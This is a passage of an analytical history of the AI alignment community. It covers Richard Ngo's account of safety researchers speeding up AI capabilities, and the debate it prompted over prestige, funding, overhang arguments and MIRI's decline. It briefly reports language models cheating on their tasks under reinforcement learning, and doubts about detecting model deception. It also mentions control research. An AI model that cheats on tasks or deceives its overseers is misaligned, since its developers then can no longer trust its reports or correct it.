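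Individual estimates of the risk show a gap more clearly. Soares's quick calculation in reply to Carlsmith gave about 77%, whereas the median in Clarke's survey was 10%. So most of the people Clarke surveyed accepted that AI might be catastrophic but did not share the near-certainty of MIRI's leaders.

Among AI experts more broadly, concern about catastrophic risks is more common than familiarity with AI safety concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The question did not limit catastrophe to misaligned AI, so someone worried only about terrorists using AI could have agreed. Many respondents did not know specific AI safety concepts. Their answers fell into two groups, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable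 agent. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about the same distinction in 2012.

### Ngo's account of what went wrong

The fullest explanation of the shift is Richard Ngo's 2026 series *What just happened?* Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, thinks the alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning AI's general power, but advanced capabilities faster instead. He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization". He argues that people who tend to do this should not have a lot of power, and that the community has not held them to account. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

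Ngo's first explanation is prestige. Karnofsky had discounted MIRI's arguments for years because experts did not endorse them, and once he changed his mind he gave most of the money to prestigious institutions. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was half of what the Future of Life Institute had received the year before, and a tenth of what Russell's Berkeley centre received. In 2017 Daniel Dewey cited the lack of support for agent foundations among AI researchers as one reason not to fund it more heavily. Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet take human-level AI seriously, so they were the wrong people to ask. He thinks MIRI's foresight was strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply.

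This is a fair criticism of how Karnofsky judged the danger, but a weaker criticism of how Open Philanthropy judged the research, because someone can see a danger early and still choose an unpromising way to deal with it. The 2016 reviewers had read the mathematics and doubted that it would help.

Ngo thinks many of the community's mistakes follow a pattern he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people think an outcome is inevitable, assume their own contribution hardly matters, and end up pushing hard towards it. His central example is the email in which Sam Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, arguing that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. He sees the same pattern in Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so the grant looked like about 3% of the total. But TechCrunch reported that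 only about $133 million in donations arrived, which made the grant more than 20%. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### How safety researchers helped build chatbots

Ngo calls the approach that replaced MIRI's "pragmatic alignment". Its followers justified their work by its expected effect on how AI would turn out. Almost any project could be justified this way, including building more powerful models, and followers hardly ever criticised anyone who misused such arguments.

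At OpenAI, Ngo writes, Amodei pushed to make the company's language models much larger, arguing partly that safety researchers needed a model that could discuss human values. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Irving supported the strategy and Christiano, as far as Ngo knows, opposed it. In 2021 another OpenAI researcher, John Schulman, led work on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting this as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up should be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

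DeepMind took longer to become interested in language models. Its leaders expected intelligence to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's early models. Irving then moved there from OpenAI and told his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which DeepMind presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said he had not expected the method to work, because it seemed too easy.

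Anthropic's first paper described an attempt to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that no such general assistant existed, so the company had to build one before aligning it. He thinks that making an assistant helpful is much the same as making it capable, and that "harmless" mostly meant avoiding offensive or politically unwelcome statements. Anthropic soon replaced some of the human feedback with AI feedback. Ngo doubts that the company can reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

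Many of these researchers also relied on the idea of an overhang. If people put off an easy improvement, somebody may later make it all at once with far more chips, and AI could then improve dangerously fast. It may therefore be safer to make the easy improvements early. Christiano used this argument to support investing in AI agents built on language models and using RLHF.

Ngo thinks the overhang argument can excuse almost anything, because a person who wants to speed up one ingredient of AI can always assume that another will slow progress later. The same reasoning could justify speeding up every ingredient. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that faster progress in algorithms would prevent an overhang of computing power, and Ngo believed him until he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for chip factories. Christiano and others now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve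 itself explosively through better software alone. If it can, early work meant to use up spare hardware brought that explosion closer.

Much of this account rests on Ngo's memory and on two recent books by journalists, and he published it without checking it with most of the people he names. After readers supplied new evidence, he withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size. He is also defending his own subject, since he now works on agent foundations, though he dismissed it for his first five years in the field. The account is more believable because he admits things that reflect badly on him, such as voting down a LessWrong post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

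If he is right, the growth in the number of alignment researchers is partly growth in product development. He has given up on the term "alignment research" for the work he wants done, and now considers agent foundations the only part of the field reliably good to promote.

### The replies

Wei Dai thought Ngo had idealised the period before the companies, when MIRI was planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. He blamed the later failures less on money and prestige than on people being bad at strategy and philosophy, and he included MIRI in that. He said the same scepticism had led him to reject an investment in Anthropic when few others did. Ngo complained that this was close to an argument against trusting anyone about anything. But Dai's specific example of MIRI's plan weakens the idea that MIRI would have led the field safely if it had kept its authority.

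Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, agreed with much of Ngo's history but thought few people could follow Ngo's advice. He argued that nobody gets credit for a step they decide not to take, giving his own group as an example. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed why language models were weak at long tasks and how it could help to have them write notes to themselves and to improve the software around them. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group did not publish the ideas and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026.

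Kulveit noticed the same problem in Ngo's choice of heroes. People admire Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI, but if he had been more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Kulveit also argued that rewards change what people believe as well as what they do. Few people consciously decide to help kill everyone for money. Their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people just produce better justifications.

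The alignment researcher John Wentworth answered that he could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, but would much rather not die. Kulveit thought he knew tens of people who could sensibly reason that way. Ngo replied that he was mainly writing for such people. He expected that small groups that give credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run, as the early LessWrong community had.

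Another commenter put more blame on deference. In this account, AI safety has no leader, so junior researchers defer instead to its most respected members, who have not asked to lead anyone, and copy their work without understanding the reasons for it. The commenter's example was control, research on preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. The commenter said that Redwood Research took up control for reasons specific to its own situation, and that many newcomers then wasted their time on it.

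The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI whose output people cannot easily check, gave the most detailed defence of pragmatic work. The researcher conceded that they would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and that it would be time to change course if those choices had made things worse, but replied that Ngo had not shown this. Nearly any real progress on alignment makes a product more valuable, because customers want an AI that does what they ask, so evidence that alignment research sped up AI does not show that the research was a mistake.

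The reply also listed ways things could have gone worse. Present AIs could cause much more havoc but mostly refrain. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for research whose results nobody can score automatically. The Anthropic researcher thought building AI from language models had probably contributed to all of this, though the arguments about overhangs looked bad in hindsight.

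Ngo and the head of the Anthropic team also disagreed about science. Ngo wants researchers to look for deep explanations instead of asking whether a method works. The team head thought this would make researchers easily swayed by intellectual fashions. For example, if debate between AIs seems to work, researchers can't tell whether the debate itself made the difference unless they have already tried plain RLHF.

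Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. He compared the situation to that of an imaginary group before the First World War that fears a catastrophic war and works on more accurate weapons, hoping they will spare civilians. The group's success attracts huge new investment in weapons. Each member can give a sensible reason for the job, but the group can no longer tell its sincere members from those making excuses. The Anthropic researcher liked the comparison and suggested testing safety work by asking whether the researcher would be glad for every rival company to read it. Some of the team's recent work does worse on this test than its earlier work, because the team publishes less, partly to protect commercial secrets.

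Neither of them could settle what would have happened otherwise. One commenter thought the outcome could be explained without any special mistake, because making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, and drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race to build it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that the community may not have been able to act differently. If 5% of a company's staff share its values and winning an internal fight takes half of them, calling leaders to account will not achieve much. A pact between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would not have been enough either. In July 2024 a Meta model was one point behind Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and a year later a model from Elon Musk's xAI matched OpenAI's o3. But by then everybody could copy methods that safety researchers had helped develop,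 so these scores are weak evidence of how quickly Meta or xAI would have progressed without those methods.

### Landau-Taylor's criticism

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, had already made a harsher version of Ngo's complaint in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He argued that people who feared AI had sped up its development by persuading ambitious entrepreneurs that it would be immensely powerful. Peter Thiel, a MIRI donor, met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event and became the company's first investor, and Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. From 2015, effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences.

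In this account, MIRI helped cause the race that later harmed it. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked MIRI's director and another leader of the movement whether raising awareness might start an arms race. He recalls that both knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. This exchange is his own recollection, but the evidence for MIRI's role in introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel does not depend on it.

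His essay also gives two explanations of why the movement lost control of its own subject. One is that the movement could not agree on a programme or discipline anyone who borrowed its reputation. The other is that it lost its names to people with smaller worries. When they started to use "AI safety", its members switched to "AI alignment", and then lost that name too. Ngo's decision to abandon the phrase "alignment research" fits this pattern.

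The other explanation is that Yudkowsky's circle failed to earn outsiders' deference. Yudkowsky promised in his essays techniques that would make people much better at thinking, and if they had worked, outsiders would have had a reason to trust his circle's judgment on hard questions. Landau-Taylor says the training did not achieve this and that the movement had dropped the ambition by about 2017, when MIRI was losing influence. But the funder's reviewers in 2016 discussed theorems and neural networks, not rationality training, so its failure probably mattered more to MIRI's admirers than to its sponsors.

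Landau-Taylor thought that slowing AI down would not help either. He believed American institutions were getting worse, so a ten-year delay would leave a less competent government in charge. He also thought a government convinced that AI was all-important would develop it for the military instead of stopping it. Readers on LessWrong replied that most people who want more time want it for technical research, which accumulates even if governments decline. They also pointed out that he had long belonged to the wider circle around LessWrong, so he was hardly an outsider. His claim in January 2025 that there was no good reason to expect human-level AI soon looks much weaker after nearly two years of rapid progress.

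### Testing the explanations against the dates

MIRI admitted the failure of its main research programme in December 2020, too late to have started the shift. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI less than a tenth of its main AI safety grants. Doubts about whether the research would ever deliver came early enough to have started it, since Open Philanthropy's advisers expressed them in 2016. Results since then have given sceptics little reason to reconsider. In 2025 a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who admires agent foundations, wrote that ten years of research did not seem to have clearly completed a tenth of the work needed. Another reader thought progress had been good for such a small group, and would have been quite hopeful if the field had a hundred years.

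Secrecy also could not have started the decline, because MIRI adopted it only in 2018, though it probably made recovery harder. But even the work that Garrabrant and Kosoy kept publishing attracted few machine-learning researchers. Ngo praises MIRI's silence as a rare case of people giving up prestige to avoid speeding up AI. Kulveit's experience in Prague suggests why this earned MIRI so little credit.

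The rise of deep learning fits the dates much better. Open Philanthropy's advisers already cited it in 2016 as one reason to doubt MIRI's work. MIRI's own researchers produced a machine-learning agenda that year, and DeepMind was building a safety team with its own money. The later success of Christiano's Alignment Research Center also supports this explanation. The center works on theory and has made slow progress, but its theory is about neural networks, and its first contest drew 197 proposals. If researchers had simply lost patience with theory, the contest should have drawn few.

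Deep learning also made experiments possible. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that new ideas usually displace old ones when an experiment favours them, and that the arguments for alignment came years before anyone could test them. Strong evidence arrived only when companies trained language models heavily with reinforcement learning and the models began to cheat on their tasks. By then the companies owned the best models, so they ran many of the experiments.

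Access to models can explain the companies' lead in the 2020s, but not what happened in 2016, when a university could still afford the chips to train a language model. Money can explain both periods. But in 2016 and 2017 the same few people believed in the machine-learning approach, advised the main funder and worked at an organisation that received its largest grant. The grant totals therefore don't show whether the money drew researchers to neural networks or went to researchers who were already working on them. The existence of DeepMind's team suggests that some would have moved to neural networks anyway.

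Employers' influence poorly explains how the disagreement with MIRI began. Amodei was complaining about MIRI's strategy by 2013, before OpenAI existed. Christiano made his case for prosaic alignment in November 2016, the year before he joined OpenAI. Employers may have had more effect later on people already working at the companies. Ngo says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he avoided thinking critically about Altman while he was there.

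Researchers outside the AI companies are not consistently more pessimistic than those inside, though they should be if employers largely determined how worried researchers are. Early in 2026 David Dalrymple, who works for a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported. Adrià Garriga-Alonso became so confident in existing methods that he quit his safety job, because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also describes becoming less worried over about five years, mainly because of how language models turned out, but guesses that the field is only 10 to 20% of the way to a solution. Irving left the companies for government work and puts the risk at about 50%. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and gives more than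 10%, well above Dalrymple's figure.

These estimates come from a few people who chose to publish them, so a moderate effect is still possible. An employer may also change what people say in public more than what they believe. Ngo noted that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned when the company began to push the frontier of AI, although Coxon did leave in protest in September 2026.

Even a large gap between company researchers and everybody else would be hard to interpret. Working for a company may make people more optimistic, but optimists are also more willing to join one, and pessimists are more likely to leave. Separating these effects would require asking the same researchers for their estimates before and after they changed jobs. In the anonymous surveys of 2020 and 2021, each person was asked only once.
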